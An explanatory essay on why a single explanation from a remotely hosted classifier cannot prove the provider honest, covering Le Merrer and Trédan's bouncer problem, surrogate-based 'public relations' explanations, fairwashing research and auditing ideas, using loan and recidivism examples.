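# Can explanations from a remotely served machine-learning model be trusted?

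## What is a remote explanation, and why might a provider lie in one?

A remote explanation is a reason that an organisation gives for an automated decision made by a model running on the organisation's own computers. Banks send such reasons when they refuse credit, and Facebook offers them through a "Why am I seeing this ad?" button on its advertisements. American and European laws push other organisations to do the same. The person who receives the reason normally cannot inspect the model to check whether the reason is true.

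Most research on explaining machine-learning models was developed for cases where the people who want the explanation also own the model. In *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem*, the computer scientists Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) argued that this approach fails when the model runs on someone else's server, where a single explanation can never rule out a lie. Most of the terms in their argument can be explained with the example of a loan application.

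### One application, one refusal

An applicant enters her income, age, job, savings and years at her current address into a form on a bank's website. Each entry is a feature, a piece of information that the bank's model can use. The website sends the completed form to the bank's server in what is called a query. The server runs a classifier, a function that assigns every possible set of feature values to one of a few classes, here "lend" or "refuse". The classifier C takes an input x and returns a decision y = C(x), where y is 0 or 1.

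The query and answer travel through an application programming interface (API), a channel that accepts inputs in a set format and returns only outputs. The applicant cannot see the model's code, the numerical weights it learned in training, or the training data, so to her the model is a black box. It is also a remote model, because it runs on a server that she can only query. The bank is the provider, which runs the model and issues both the decision and the explanation. An observer is anyone who tries to check the bank from outside, such as the applicant, a group of applicants comparing letters, or an auditor.

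The bank refuses her and explains that her annual income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her the loan if her income had been £45,000. This explanation is adapted from an example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). It is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a method separate from the model produced it after the decision. A small decision tree needs no such method, because anyone can read off the path that led to the refusal. Models with dozens or hundreds of features are too complex to read this way, so they need a separate method to supply the reason.

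### What the explanation methods compute

Three methods dominate the discussion. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which builds a simple model that imitates the real one around a single input. The software makes many altered copies of the applicant's file, submits each to the real model and records the answers. It then fits a short linear formula to those answers, giving more weight to copies that more closely resemble the original file. The features with the largest coefficients become the explanation. LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g matches the real model f in the neighbourhood π of the input, and Ω penalises complexity. One of the paper's timing examples uses 5,000 altered copies to explain a single prediction.

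SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The features are the players. The payoff is the gap between the model's average output and its output for this applicant. Feature i receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

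where F is the set of all features and v(S) is the output one would expect from the model knowing only the features in S. In words: add the features one at a time, note how far each one moves the expected output, and average over every possible order. Suppose the average credit score is 0.50, knowing the applicant's income alone lowers it to 0.30, knowing her postcode alone lowers it to 0.45, and knowing both lowers it to 0.20. Income accounts for a drop of 0.20 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes second, so its share is 0.225. The postcode gets the remaining 0.075. With two features this takes a minute on paper. With twenty there are more than a million subsets, and so Lundberg and Lee estimate the values from a sample of model evaluations.

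A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change, as in the £45,000 sentence. Wachter and colleagues find one by searching for an input x′ that gets the desired result and is as close as possible to the real input x. Their preferred distance adds up the changes in all the features, dividing each by how much that feature typically varies across the population. This favours explanations that change only one or two features, which a person can read and act on. The search tries a file, gets the model's score, adjusts the file and tries again. Their implementation used the kind of optimiser that trains neural networks, which needs the model's internal gradients as well as its scores.

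Each method therefore works only for someone who can query the model at will. Le Merrer and Trédan point out that LIME and similar tools set no limit on the number of queries, which suits designers inspecting a model in-house. A loan applicant who sent her bank 5,000 slightly different versions of her application would probably trigger a fraud check before she got an explanation. In practice, the bank runs the method and gives her the result.

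### The developer and the applicant

That access makes explanations very useful to a developer. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a text classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer who sees this knows not to trust the accuracy figure and knows what to fix. She chose the explanation method, ran it on the model herself and can run it again on another message if the first result looks odd.

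The applicant has only her own input, the bank's decision and a one-sentence explanation. She can confirm that she earns £30,000 and that the bank refused her, but not that her income had anything to do with the refusal.

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative from adversarial contexts by the interests of the two sides, since the software can be identical in both. In a cooperative context, everyone wants the same thing from the explanation. The plainest case is model debugging, and another is a company building a skin-cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. In an adversarial context, the interests conflict. The applicant may want the reason for her refusal so that she can contest it as discriminatory. The bank knows this when it writes the reason, and would do best to give one she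 cannot contest.

Their argument about trust follows from this. People come to trust a human expert over time by testing the expert's predictions and explanations against what happens, or by having another expert do so. An expert who expects these tests has a reason to be truthful, since a bad explanation would make people trust the expert less later. Without later tests, that reason disappears. The loan refusal is a one-off exchange that ends when the applicant gets her explanation.

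A bank that sends out refusals all year has a reputation to protect, but this deters it from lying only if somebody can discover the lie. If ten thousand applicants each receive one explanation they can't test, and never compare them, they put no more pressure on the bank than a single applicant would. Bordt and colleagues list the absence of sensible tests as a separate way for trust to fail.

These methods are already routine in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 81% of firms using AI employed some explainability method and that 64% used Shapley values, the quantity SHAP computes. More than half used three or more methods. The survey did not measure how many of the results reach customers, and much of this work may therefore be the cooperative kind. It does show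 that many lenders have these tools, often with several to choose from.

### The bouncer, and what the bank might want to hide

Le Merrer and Trédan compare the provider to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of the colour of their skin. Saying so would be admitting an offence, so he gives another reason that the person is likely to accept. In an interview with Kayser-Bril (2019) for *"Explainable AI" doesn't work for online services*, the two researchers gave the wrong shoes or the wrong shirt as examples. The person is wearing those shoes and has been turned away, so the reason fits everything she can see. If anything, the lie is harder to detect online, because people in a queue can watch who gets in after them, while an applicant on a bank's website can't see what happens to other applicants.

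Le Merrer and Trédan divide a model's inputs into legitimate features, which the provider is willing to name in an explanation, and discriminatory features, which it uses but does not want to admit using. A fraud signal that the bank keeps secret is discriminatory in this sense, even if the bank applies it in the same way to men and women, and to citizens and foreigners.

The most obvious motive for lying is legal risk. If a bank told an applicant it had refused her because of her sex, she could use the explanation as evidence in a lawsuit. A provider may also want to protect trade secrets, since a competitor can copy a useful predictor once refusal letters mention it. Another motive is to stop applicants from gaming the model. Some features predict repayment only while applicants don't know they count, because people who know can change them without becoming more likely to repay. Finally,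 a provider may want to hide a feature that is lawful but would look terrible in the press.

Several of these motives are respectable. Wachter and colleagues list protecting trade secrets, the need to prevent gaming, and the privacy of other people among the ordinary reasons organisations resist explaining their algorithms. But when a law or a customer requires a reason, a provider with something to protect can't stay silent and must either reveal the feature it used or name a different one.

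Providers may also shape explanations for profit. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, describe two hypothetical examples. In one, a job applicant is told that she would have reached the next round if her CV had listed Python, and an advertisement for a Python course appears beside the message. In the other, a lender gives easy, practical advice to the customers it wants and tells the rest to double their income or change their age. The lender's model may be entirely fair, but the lender discriminates through the explanations. These examples suggest that a provider could have motives for manipulating explanations other than hiding its use of a forbidden input.

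### Lies, selective truths and honest failures

A provider lies when it knowingly tells the applicant something false about how its model behaves. This definition needs defending, because Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision. LIME measures how the output changes for inputs similar to the applicant's, SHAP compares her with a reference population, and no mathematical fact settles which of them measures a feature's "real" contribution. If there is no true reason, it may seem that a provider cannot lie about it.

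But an explanation can be false even if there is no single best true explanation. Suppose the bank says that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan, but its model refuses the same application when the income is changed to £45,000. The bank's statement is false, whichever explanation method one prefers. The vaguer claim that low income "was relevant" is far harder to prove false, so a dishonest provider has good reason to use it.

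A provider can also use selective truth, giving whichever correct explanation suits it. Goethals and colleagues applied ten algorithms that search for counterfactuals, or changes that would reverse a decision, to one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm changed only the entry for a bank account, another changed only the entry for other investments, and a third changed all fourteen entries, including sex. A bank that would rather not discuss sex could send either of the first two answers without saying anything untrue.

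The omission can also happen without any intent to deceive. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam score. In the final version of the experiment, the counterfactuals for black students changed both their exam score and their race, while those for white students changed only the exam score. A white student's explanation would not have mentioned race, although the same model was using it. Leaving a protected feature out of an explanation is therefore not evidence that the decision didn't depend on it, even though naming the feature is evidence that it did.

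An explanation can also be wrong when the provider is honest. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that LIME may have no faithful explanation where the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, because LIME approximates it with a linear model. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that LIME's procedure itself introduces uncertainty. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial supervisors, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) list inaccuracy, instability and the risk of misleading explanations among the limitations of current techniques.

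Real cases can be hard to classify. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, alleges that employees filling in refusal notices chose reasons from a drop-down menu that lacked some of those the company's models relied on, such as the default rate at an applicant's college. When the actual reason was missing, they allegedly picked another. It also alleges that when software meant to generate reasons automatically produced none, an employee had to work out why the model had refused the loan without any insight into the model. Earnest denies the allegations but agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement that, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025), the Attorney General announced on 10 July 2025.

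The Attorney General alleged that some of those reasons were false, and an employee who swapped one reason for another presumably knew it. But the allegations about the notices describe a badly designed menu, not a plan to conceal anything. An applicant who received one of the letters could not have told whether a false reason came from a bad menu or from deliberate concealment.

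## Why can a single explanation never show that the provider is honest?

An applicant with one refusal letter from a bank can compare the reason in it only with her own file and the decision. Le Merrer and Trédan built a formal model of her position to find out whether these comparisons could ever show that the reason is true. Their assumptions favor her, since the bank must always give a reason that is complete and agrees with the decision. Even then, she cannot tell an honest bank from a dishonest one.

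### Legitimate and discriminatory classifiers

The model splits every input into two parts,

$$x=(x_l,\;x_d),$$

where the first part holds the legitimate features and the second holds the discriminatory ones. Imagine a bank that looks only at income and citizenship. It lends to citizens who earn at least £25,000 and to foreigners who earn at least £45,000. The bank will happily discuss income but does not want to mention citizenship, so income belongs to the first part and citizenship to the second.

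A classifier is legitimate if changing the discriminatory part never changes its decision:

$$C(x_l,x_d)=C(x_l,x_d')\quad\text{for all } x_l,\,x_d,\,x_d'.$$

A classifier with even one exception is discriminatory. This bank's classifier is discriminatory because it grants the loan to a citizen on £30,000 and refuses it to a foreigner on £30,000. The definition covers only how the classifier behaves, not what the bank intended or how many people it affected. The observer has to work out from outside which kind of classifier the bank is running.

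### What a true reason would establish

Researchers have no agreed definition of an explanation, so Le Merrer and Trédan ask for one logical property. If *a* explains the decision *b*, then *a* must imply *b*, so the decision is *b* whenever *a* holds. "We refuse everyone who earns less than £45,000" has this form. If the statement is true, an applicant who earns less than that would be refused whatever her citizenship, so her refusal cannot have depended on it.

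The counterfactual sentence in the applicant's letter is a weaker claim than this. At the imaginary bank, a foreigner earning £30,000 would have received the loan if she had earned £45,000, and the bank can truthfully tell her so without mentioning citizenship. The explanation is false only if the bank presents £45,000 as the threshold for everyone.

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, give a precise version of "a implies b". They define a sufficient reason as a set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision whatever else is true of her, where removing any fact would lose the guarantee. In one of their examples, a college admits applicants who pass an entrance exam and meet at least one of four conditions: they have applied before, have high grades, have work experience or come from a rich hometown. Susan passed the exam, has high grades and comes from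 a rich hometown, but she is a first-time applicant without work experience. Her admission has two sufficient reasons, the exam together with her grades and the exam together with her hometown.

Suppose the college should not consider hometowns. Susan's admission is unbiased, since her grades would have got her in from any hometown. But the classifier is still biased, because it admits a first-time applicant who passed the exam but has poor grades and no work experience only if she comes from a rich hometown. If the college tells Susan that she got in because of her exam and her grades, the explanation is true and unobjectionable, but she learns nothing about the bias from it.

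*Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) defines a decision as biased if every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature. If only some of them do, the decision is unbiased, but the classifier is certain to make a biased decision about someone else. Le Merrer and Trédan therefore go slightly too far in treating any true reason that names a discriminatory feature as proof that the decision itself was discriminatory. If the college had given Susan a reason that included her hometown, it would have revealed that its classifier was biased, even though her own admission did not depend on where she came from.

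An applicant may therefore want to know whether her citizenship affected her refusal, or whether the bank uses citizenship at all. Le Merrer and Trédan's model addresses the second question. A true rule that names only legitimate features answers the first but may leave the second open. A bank that is willing to lie can leave her without an answer to either.

### What the applicant can check

In Le Merrer and Trédan's model, the applicant can check two things about the reason the bank gives. It must fit her case, so the bank cannot cite an income of £20,000 if she earns £30,000. It must also fit the decision, so the bank cannot reject her application and give a reason for approving it.

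Neither check tests whether the reason implies the decision. The statement "we refuse everyone who earns less than £45,000" is about everyone, but the applicant can see only that she earns less than £45,000 and was refused, which is consistent with the rule. The rule is false only if someone else who earns less than £45,000 gets the loan. The bank might lend to a citizen who earns £30,000, for example, but her letter contains nothing about other applicants.

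### The public relations attack

This gap allows the provider to carry out what Le Merrer and Trédan call a public relations attack. The bank first computes its real decision y = C(x). It then builds a surrogate, a second classifier C′, that satisfies two conditions:

$$\begin{aligned}&\text{coherence:} && C'(x_l)=y\\ &\text{legitimacy:} && C' \text{ ignores every discriminatory feature.}\end{aligned}$$

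Finally, the bank explains the surrogate's decision and sends that explanation out with the real decision. For the foreigner on £30,000, "refuse everyone below £45,000" is a suitable surrogate. When a citizen on £20,000 applies, the bank can build another, "refuse everyone below £25,000". Each letter can have its own surrogate, and the bank never uses any of them to decide a loan. The explanation may describe the surrogate accurately, but the bank lies when it presents it as a description of the model that made the decision.

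The attack passes both of the applicant's checks whenever the bank can find a surrogate that meets the coherence and legitimacy conditions. Coherence means the stated reason fits the decision, and the reason also fits her case because the bank uses her real income. Legitimacy means the letter doesn't mention citizenship.

It always can. Let z stand for any combination of legitimate features, and define

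$$C'(z)=\begin{cases}y & \text{if } z=x_l\\ 1-y & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This function gives the applicant's decision to anyone whose legitimate features match hers exactly and the opposite decision to everyone else. It is coherent because it returns y for her, and legitimate because it uses no discriminatory features. The argument holds for any applicant, any real classifier the bank might use and either decision, so such a surrogate always exists.

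The reason this function gives is roughly "because it is specifically you". Le Merrer and Trédan concede that it might not fit any explanation framework, and no bank would want to send it. They need the function only to prove that a surrogate exists. They also give an algorithm that produces more believable surrogates by removing the discriminatory tests from a decision tree.

### How many surrogates a bank can choose from

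A counting argument shows that the bank has many other options. Suppose the legitimate features can take only a finite number n of combinations of values, so that there are 2ⁿ legitimate classifiers. Each has an opposite that makes the other decision for every combination. Exactly one classifier in each such pair refuses our applicant, so exactly half of them, 2ⁿ⁻¹, refuse her, and any of these meets both conditions for a surrogate. A bank that picked legitimate classifiers at random would need two attempts on average to find one.

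A small case shows what these surrogates look like. Suppose the legitimate features are income and savings, and each is either low or high. There are four combinations and so sixteen legitimate classifiers. Eight of them refuse an applicant who is low on both. Four of the eight are ordinary lending rules:

- refuse anyone with a low income
- refuse anyone with low savings
- refuse only people who are low on both
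- refuse anyone who is low on either.

A fifth rule refuses everybody. The remaining three are absurd. One of them, for example, lends only to people with a high income and low savings.

The figure of one half comes from counting absurd rules along with sensible ones. Suppose the applicant rejects any rule under which having more income or more savings could turn an approval into a refusal. Only six of the sixteen classifiers remain, and five of them refuse her. Only one of the six refuses an applicant with a high income and high savings, and that one refuses everybody. A bank can therefore find a plausible excuse for refusing a weak application more easily than for refusing a strong one. A strong applicant whom the bank turns away has better grounds for suspicion, although a real bank has many more than these two features to choose from and may find one that counts against her.

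### Why one query settles nothing

In Le Merrer and Trédan's "bouncer problem", an observer must use a given number of queries, each of which returns a decision and an explanation, to decide whether the classifier is discriminatory. The problem has no solution with only one query.

Suppose Bank A refuses everyone who earns less than £45,000, whatever their citizenship, and explains its decisions honestly. Bank B has the lower threshold for citizens but explains its decisions using Bank A's rule as a surrogate. A foreigner who earns £30,000 gets the same letter from both. Any test that judges honesty from this letter alone must reach the same verdict for both banks, so it is wrong about one of them.

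A test that involves chance does no better. If it flags the sender of this letter as dishonest 30% of the time, it wrongly flags Bank A 30% of the time and misses Bank B 70% of the time. Changing the percentage reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

Choosing the input cleverly doesn't help, because Bank B can build a surrogate for any input. A more detailed explanation doesn't help either. Even if Bank B sent the applicant the surrogate's complete source code, and she ran it on her own file and got the same refusal, she wouldn't know whether that code had made the decision. She would need to compare its output with the bank's decisions about other people, which takes more than one query. Two applicants with identical legitimate features but different decisions would expose the lie, and every discriminatory classifier has at least one such pair.

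The argument is equally awkward for Bank A, which can't clear itself with any single letter, because Bank B could send the same one.

Le Merrer and Trédan presented this as a proof of impossibility in their 2019 preprint, and the headline on Kayser-Bril's article included the words "now there's proof". In the abstract of the 2020 journal version, they write that they "observe" the impossibility, and they retitled the relevant passage from "An Impossibility Result" to "An observation". The mathematics of the one-query case stayed the same. In both versions, the proof is a single line that uses the function that singles out one input.

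Both versions also describe the result as a formal proof of why nobody can trust Facebook's explanations of its advertisements. This is right if it means that one explanation gives a user no grounds for trust. But the argument applies equally to a provider that has never lied, so it is not evidence that Facebook's explanations are false. How often providers lie is a factual question, and the model does not include their incentives or the penalties they face.

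A single explanation can still be useful for other purposes. Bordt and colleagues note that people also want explanations for recourse, meaning advice on how to get a better decision next time. A true explanation can provide this even if it leaves something out. The foreigner who learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan can act on that, even though the bank hasn't told her about its lower threshold for citizens. If she reaches £45,000, applies again with nothing else changed and is refused again, she has reason to doubt what the bank told her, but finding this out takes a second query.

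### Is this more than a truism?

One data point never determines a function, which is clear without a formal model. But an explanation is supposed to contain more than a data point. "We refuse everyone who earns less than £45,000" covers thousands of people, and an applicant who could rely on it would learn far more than her own result.

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) proves that if the provider answers truthfully, one query is enough to establish whether a linear classifier uses a particular feature. Such a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The auditor, who knows that the hidden model is of this type, submits one input and receives the decision along with the closest counterfactual (the nearest input, by straight-line distance, that gets a different decision).

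A linear classifier separates "lend" from "refuse" with a flat boundary, and the shortest path from a point to a flat surface meets it at a right angle. Along that path, each feature changes in proportion to its weight. If the closest counterfactual raises income by four units, raises savings by two and leaves sex unchanged, the weights are in the ratio 2 : 1 : 0. Sex then has no effect on any decision, because a linear classifier applies the same weights to everybody. Without explanations, the best known methods for learning such a classifier need more queries as the number of features grows.

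An explanation that is guaranteed to be true can settle a question that a single data point cannot settle alone. Le Merrer and Trédan show that it no longer does this without the guarantee. Yadav and colleagues assume an honest provider, but acknowledge that without this assumption an auditor cannot detect a provider that takes all its decisions and explanations from an entirely different model. They suggest giving the model to a trusted third party who would answer the auditor's queries.

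A provider can also give correct decisions with false explanations, as in the public relations attack. The auditor can test a supposed counterfactual with a second query, submitting it as a new input to see whether the decision changes. Checking that no closer counterfactual exists is much harder, and may be computationally intractable for some kinds of model.

But honesty alone is not enough, because the theorem depends on how the provider measures distance. Under the distance that Wachter and colleagues prefer, the closest counterfactual for a linear classifier usually changes only one feature, the one that moves the score most per unit of distance. An honest bank that used this method might tell every refused applicant to raise her income, no matter how much weight its model gave to sex.

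Some truthful explanations are even weaker. An anchor explanation describes a region around the applicant in which the decision always or nearly always stays the same. Yadav and colleagues show that, in the worst case, an auditor of a linear classifier learns nothing from a true anchor beyond the decision itself, though typical anchors reduced the number of queries in their experiments. A single explanation is conclusive only if it is true, the method is informative and the model has a suitable shape, and the applicant usually can't confirm any of these conditions.

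### What the model simplifies

Le Merrer and Trédan's classifier has only two possible decisions, but the argument works much the same with more. If a bank sorted people into five credit grades, a fifth of the legitimate classifiers, instead of half, would give the applicant her actual grade. The function that singles out one input would still work, since it could give her grade to anyone with her legitimate features and some other grade to everyone else.

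Requiring exact rules is a larger idealisation. LIME and SHAP produce a list of weights, and a sentence such as "low income was relevant to the refusal" does not imply any particular decision. Le Merrer and Trédan deliberately chose the stricter form to constrain the provider as much as possible. Relaxing their requirements makes lying easier, because every lie that met them still passes and so do some that would have failed. For example, a bank that may give an incomplete reason can mention income and leave out citizenship, without needing a surrogate. If it may answer with an example of a similar customer who failed to repay, the applicant has no rule to check.

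The model also leaves out proxies, which are features that stand in for others. Yadav and colleagues give the example of a home postcode, which may act as a proxy for race in loan decisions. A bank that never looks at race but refuses applicants from certain postcodes has a legitimate classifier under the definition above, as long as it is willing to name the postcode. Its explanations could all be true even if most of the people it refused were of one race. Adding proxies to the model would make the applicant's task harder, so the impossibility would still hold.

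The assumption that a user can check the facts about herself is also generous. A loan applicant knows her own income, but someone looking at an advertisement may not know which interests the platform has recorded for her, and then she can't tell whether the reason applies to her.

### Reasons that outsiders can check

Stricter requirements for explanations might make lying harder. Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, tested this with criminal records from Broward County, Florida, where courts used a commercial tool called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. They required every justification to be simple and consistent with public data. It could name at most two features and could not mention age, sex or race. One of their examples claims that people with two earlier juvenile felony convictions who now face a felony charge are significantly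 less likely to reoffend than defendants in general.

The researchers used 4,937 past cases as the public record and tried to justify decisions in 1,235 others. One of their simulated decision systems was openly racist, ranking defendants by race and labelling them high-risk or low-risk accordingly, in the same proportions as COMPAS. Another was an oracle that always predicted correctly who would reoffend. For each case, they searched every permitted combination of features for a justification of the decision.

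They found one for 88.2% of the racist system's decisions and 91.7% of the oracle's. In 846 cases (68%), they could have justified either label. Allowing three features instead of two barely changed the results. Part of this success comes from the search itself, because when a provider tries many comparisons, some will look statistically significant by chance. A defendant who checks one comparison against the records finds it significant, but she doesn't know how many others the provider tried first.

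These justifications differ from the explanations in Le Merrer and Trédan's model because they describe how past defendants behaved, not how the system decides. They do show that a provider can no longer defend every decision when its reasons must be simple and outsiders can check them. The racist system had no supporting justification in 146 cases, but the oracle had none in 103, so a missing justification is weak evidence of racism.

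The figures also show roughly how little a defendant learns from one letter. Suppose she initially thinks she is equally likely to be facing the racist system or the oracle. If she receives a justification that passes her check against the public records, the probability that the system is racist falls from 50% to 49%. If the provider can't find such a justification, that probability rises to 59%.

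## How does a provider construct a false explanation that fits?

A provider that wants to deceive thousands of people needs software that automatically produces surrogates resembling ordinary rules. Le Merrer and Trédan produce them by editing the provider's own decision tree for each person. Other researchers search for one simple model that makes the provider look fair to a whole group.

### Pruning a decision tree

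A decision tree is a series of tests. Each test is a node, the answer determines which branch a person follows, and the path ends in a leaf that holds the decision. Le Merrer and Trédan describe a club whose tree first tests whether a person is in disguise. Disguised people are then let in only if they are under 60, while people without a disguise face a test about pink socks instead. The club does not want to reveal that it uses age.

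An honest club would read the reason off the path. It would tell a disguised person over 60, "You cannot enter because we do not let in disguised people over 60." A dishonest club does the following each time somebody arrives:

1. Run the real tree and record the decision.
2. Make a copy of the tree.
3. Work down the copy from the top. Delete every node that tests a discriminatory feature, along with the branch this person did not take, and connect the node above directly to the branch she did take.
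4. Read the reason off her path through the edited copy, and send it with the real decision.

For the disguised person over 60, the third step deletes the age test and connects "disguised" directly to "bounce". Her explanation is now "You cannot enter because we do not let in disguised people." For a disguised person under 60, the same step connects "disguised" to "enter", and his explanation is "You can enter because we allow disguised people." Each explanation fits the person who receives it and neither mentions age, but the two contradict each other.

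The same procedure works on the bank with different income thresholds for citizens and foreigners. If its tree tests citizenship first and income second, the bank can delete the citizenship test and leave each applicant with the income threshold for her group. The bank doesn't have to invent either rule, because both are already in its tree.

The printed algorithm differs slightly from the paper's illustration of it. Wherever the printed version keeps a legitimate test, it replaces the branch the person did not take with a dummy leaf that gives the opposite decision. The surrogate for the disguised person over 60 would then admit everyone without a disguise, whereas the illustration keeps the pink-socks test. Both versions give her the real decision and the same explanation, because the explanation covers only the path she took.

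The difference would matter if the club had to hand over the whole surrogate. Le Merrer and Trédan state in their proof that the surrogate agrees with the real tree for everyone who shares the person's discriminatory features. This is true of the illustrated trees, but the trees with dummy leaves give wrong decisions for some undisguised people over 60. A club that kept the untaken branches could therefore give one complete tree to all its customers over 60. Those customers could compare all their decisions and find no contradiction unless they included a younger person's decision.

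The editing takes little computation, since the provider only prunes a tree it already has. The resulting explanations are also fairly believable if enough legitimate tests remain, because the provider really uses those tests. But if a club's tree tests only gender, admitting men and refusing women, deleting that test leaves a single leaf. The club then has to tell a woman "We never let anyone in" and a man "We always let everyone in", and the woman can refute her explanation by seeing one man admitted.

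The method also requires a single decision tree to prune. A neural network has no single node that tests age, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, may test it in hundreds of places. A provider that uses one of these can instead train a simple surrogate model to imitate the real one.

### One surrogate for a whole group

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) gave the name "fairwashing" to the practice of creating a false impression that a company's models are fair. In their main scenario, a group of people, called the suing group, complain about unfair decisions and demand one explanation that covers all of them. The company answers with a rule list, a short sequence of if-then rules that ends with a default decision for anyone no rule covers.

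Their program, LaundryML, looks for rule lists that minimise

$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement}+\beta\cdot\text{unfairness}+\lambda K.$$

Disagreement is the share of the group for whom the list and the real model give different decisions. Fidelity is the share for whom they give the same decision. Unfairness is the difference between the rates at which two groups, such as men and women, receive the favourable decision. K is the number of rules in the list. A company that cares more about looking fair than about matching its real decisions chooses a higher β. A higher λ produces shorter lists.

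After finding the best list, LaundryML bans one of its conditions and searches again, repeating this to collect different lists. The researchers generated 50 lists for each setting. From those that were at most half as unfair as the real model, they picked the one with the highest fidelity.

They tested this on two random forests. One predicted from 1994 US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other predicted reoffending from Florida criminal records.

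| Dataset | Sensitive feature | Unfairness of real model | Unfairness of rule list | Fidelity of rule list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Sex | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| ProPublica Recidivism | Race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

The income rule list is much more convincing than the recidivism one. It gives a different answer from the real model for about one person in eleven, compared with one in four for recidivism. The researchers also ran an auditing tool that ranks features by their influence on a model's output. Sex ranked second in the real income model and last in its rule list. Race fell from fifth in the real recidivism model to thirteenth in its rule list. An auditor who examined only the rule lists would have concluded that neither feature mattered much.

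A surrogate can agree with a model on most decisions and still look much fairer. Suppose a bank has 500 citizens and 500 foreigners among its applicants, and lends to 300 of the citizens and 200 of the foreigners. Its approval rates are 60% and 40%, a gap of 0.20. A surrogate that copies every decision but approves 50 of the foreigners the bank refused would raise the foreigners' approval rate to 50%. This halves the gap, yet the surrogate still agrees with the bank on 95% of the applicants. Fidelity counts all disagreements equally, so a provider can choose the few that most improve its image.

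A provider can also use LaundryML to answer individual complaints. It then measures unfairness only among the people most similar to the complainant (the nearest tenth of the suing group), and the researchers kept only rule lists that gave the complainant the decision actually received. They tried this for 2,634 women in the income data and 285 black defendants, all of whom had received the unfavourable prediction and had some measurable unfairness among their neighbours. With the highest β, they found a suitable list for everyone, and all the women's lists had an unfairness of zero. Like the public relations attack, this version gives each person a separate surrogate, but it penalises unequal results among similar people instead of requiring the surrogate to ignore sex or race.

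### New complainants and new models

A company that hands over a rule list may have to defend it later, when more people complain or after it has retrained its model. If the list fitted only the original group, these events might expose it as false. The 2019 experiments gave some reason to hope for this, since fidelity tended to be slightly lower for people outside the suing group.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* with four datasets, four types of real model and four definitions of fairness. As surrogates, they used rule lists, decision trees and logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. The logistic regressions that were at most half as unfair as the real model still had fidelities above 92% on the income data, 96% on a Portuguese bank's marketing data, 81% on the Florida criminal records and 90% on Taiwanese credit-card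 data.

The credit-card figure is less impressive than it looks because the real models there had unfairness scores of only 0.01 to 0.04, so a surrogate could halve them by changing very few decisions. Of the four datasets, the criminal records had the lowest fidelity, and the real models there were much more unfair. Fairwashing seems to become harder as the real model becomes more unfair.

The surrogates did almost as well on people outside the suing group. An auditor who held back a second group of complainants for a surprise test would catch the few surrogates whose fidelity dropped sharply but miss most of the others.

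Many surrogates also fit models other than the one they were built to explain. One surrogate, built to explain a neural network trained on the income data, agreed with that network 95% of the time. It agreed with three other types of model, which stood in for a company replacing its system, 94%, 95% and 93% of the time. The researchers had trained all four models on the same data, so the models presumably agreed about most people. The surrogate might not fit as well if a company retrained on new data. Some surrogates in these experiments did not transfer to other models under the fairness limits the researchers had set.

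### Which lie is safer for the provider?

A pruned tree always agrees with the decision it accompanies, so a person can't catch the provider by checking only their own letter. But the provider needs a different tree for each person, or at least for each combination of discriminatory features, so two people who compare letters may find contradictions.

Everyone receives the same rule list, so no two people get conflicting explanations, but the list contradicts some of the decisions. In the income experiment, about one person in eleven could apply the published rules to herself and get a different result from the one she had received. She could do this without sending a second query or talking to anyone.

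Le Merrer and Trédan regard such a contradiction as direct proof of manipulation. They are right if the provider has claimed that the rule list makes its decisions. But a simple model rarely imitates a complicated one perfectly, and a provider can truthfully call its list an approximation. Counting the contradictions doesn't show whether the provider is being deceptive either, because in the 2021 experiments, surrogates built to look fair had nearly the same fidelity as surrogates built without any fairness requirement.

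A provider could also combine the two methods by sending the rule list to everyone whose decision it matches and building individual surrogates for the rest. Most letters would then be consistent with one another, and none would contradict the decision it came with. But the provider could never publish the list, because the people with individual surrogates would see that its result for them differed from the decision they received.

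### Looking for lopsided errors

An auditor may not be able to detect fairwashing from the total number of errors, but the provider needs those errors to occur in particular cases. In the example with 1,000 applicants, the surrogate agreed with the bank about all the citizens but only 90% of the foreigners. An auditor who compared the two groups would notice the difference.

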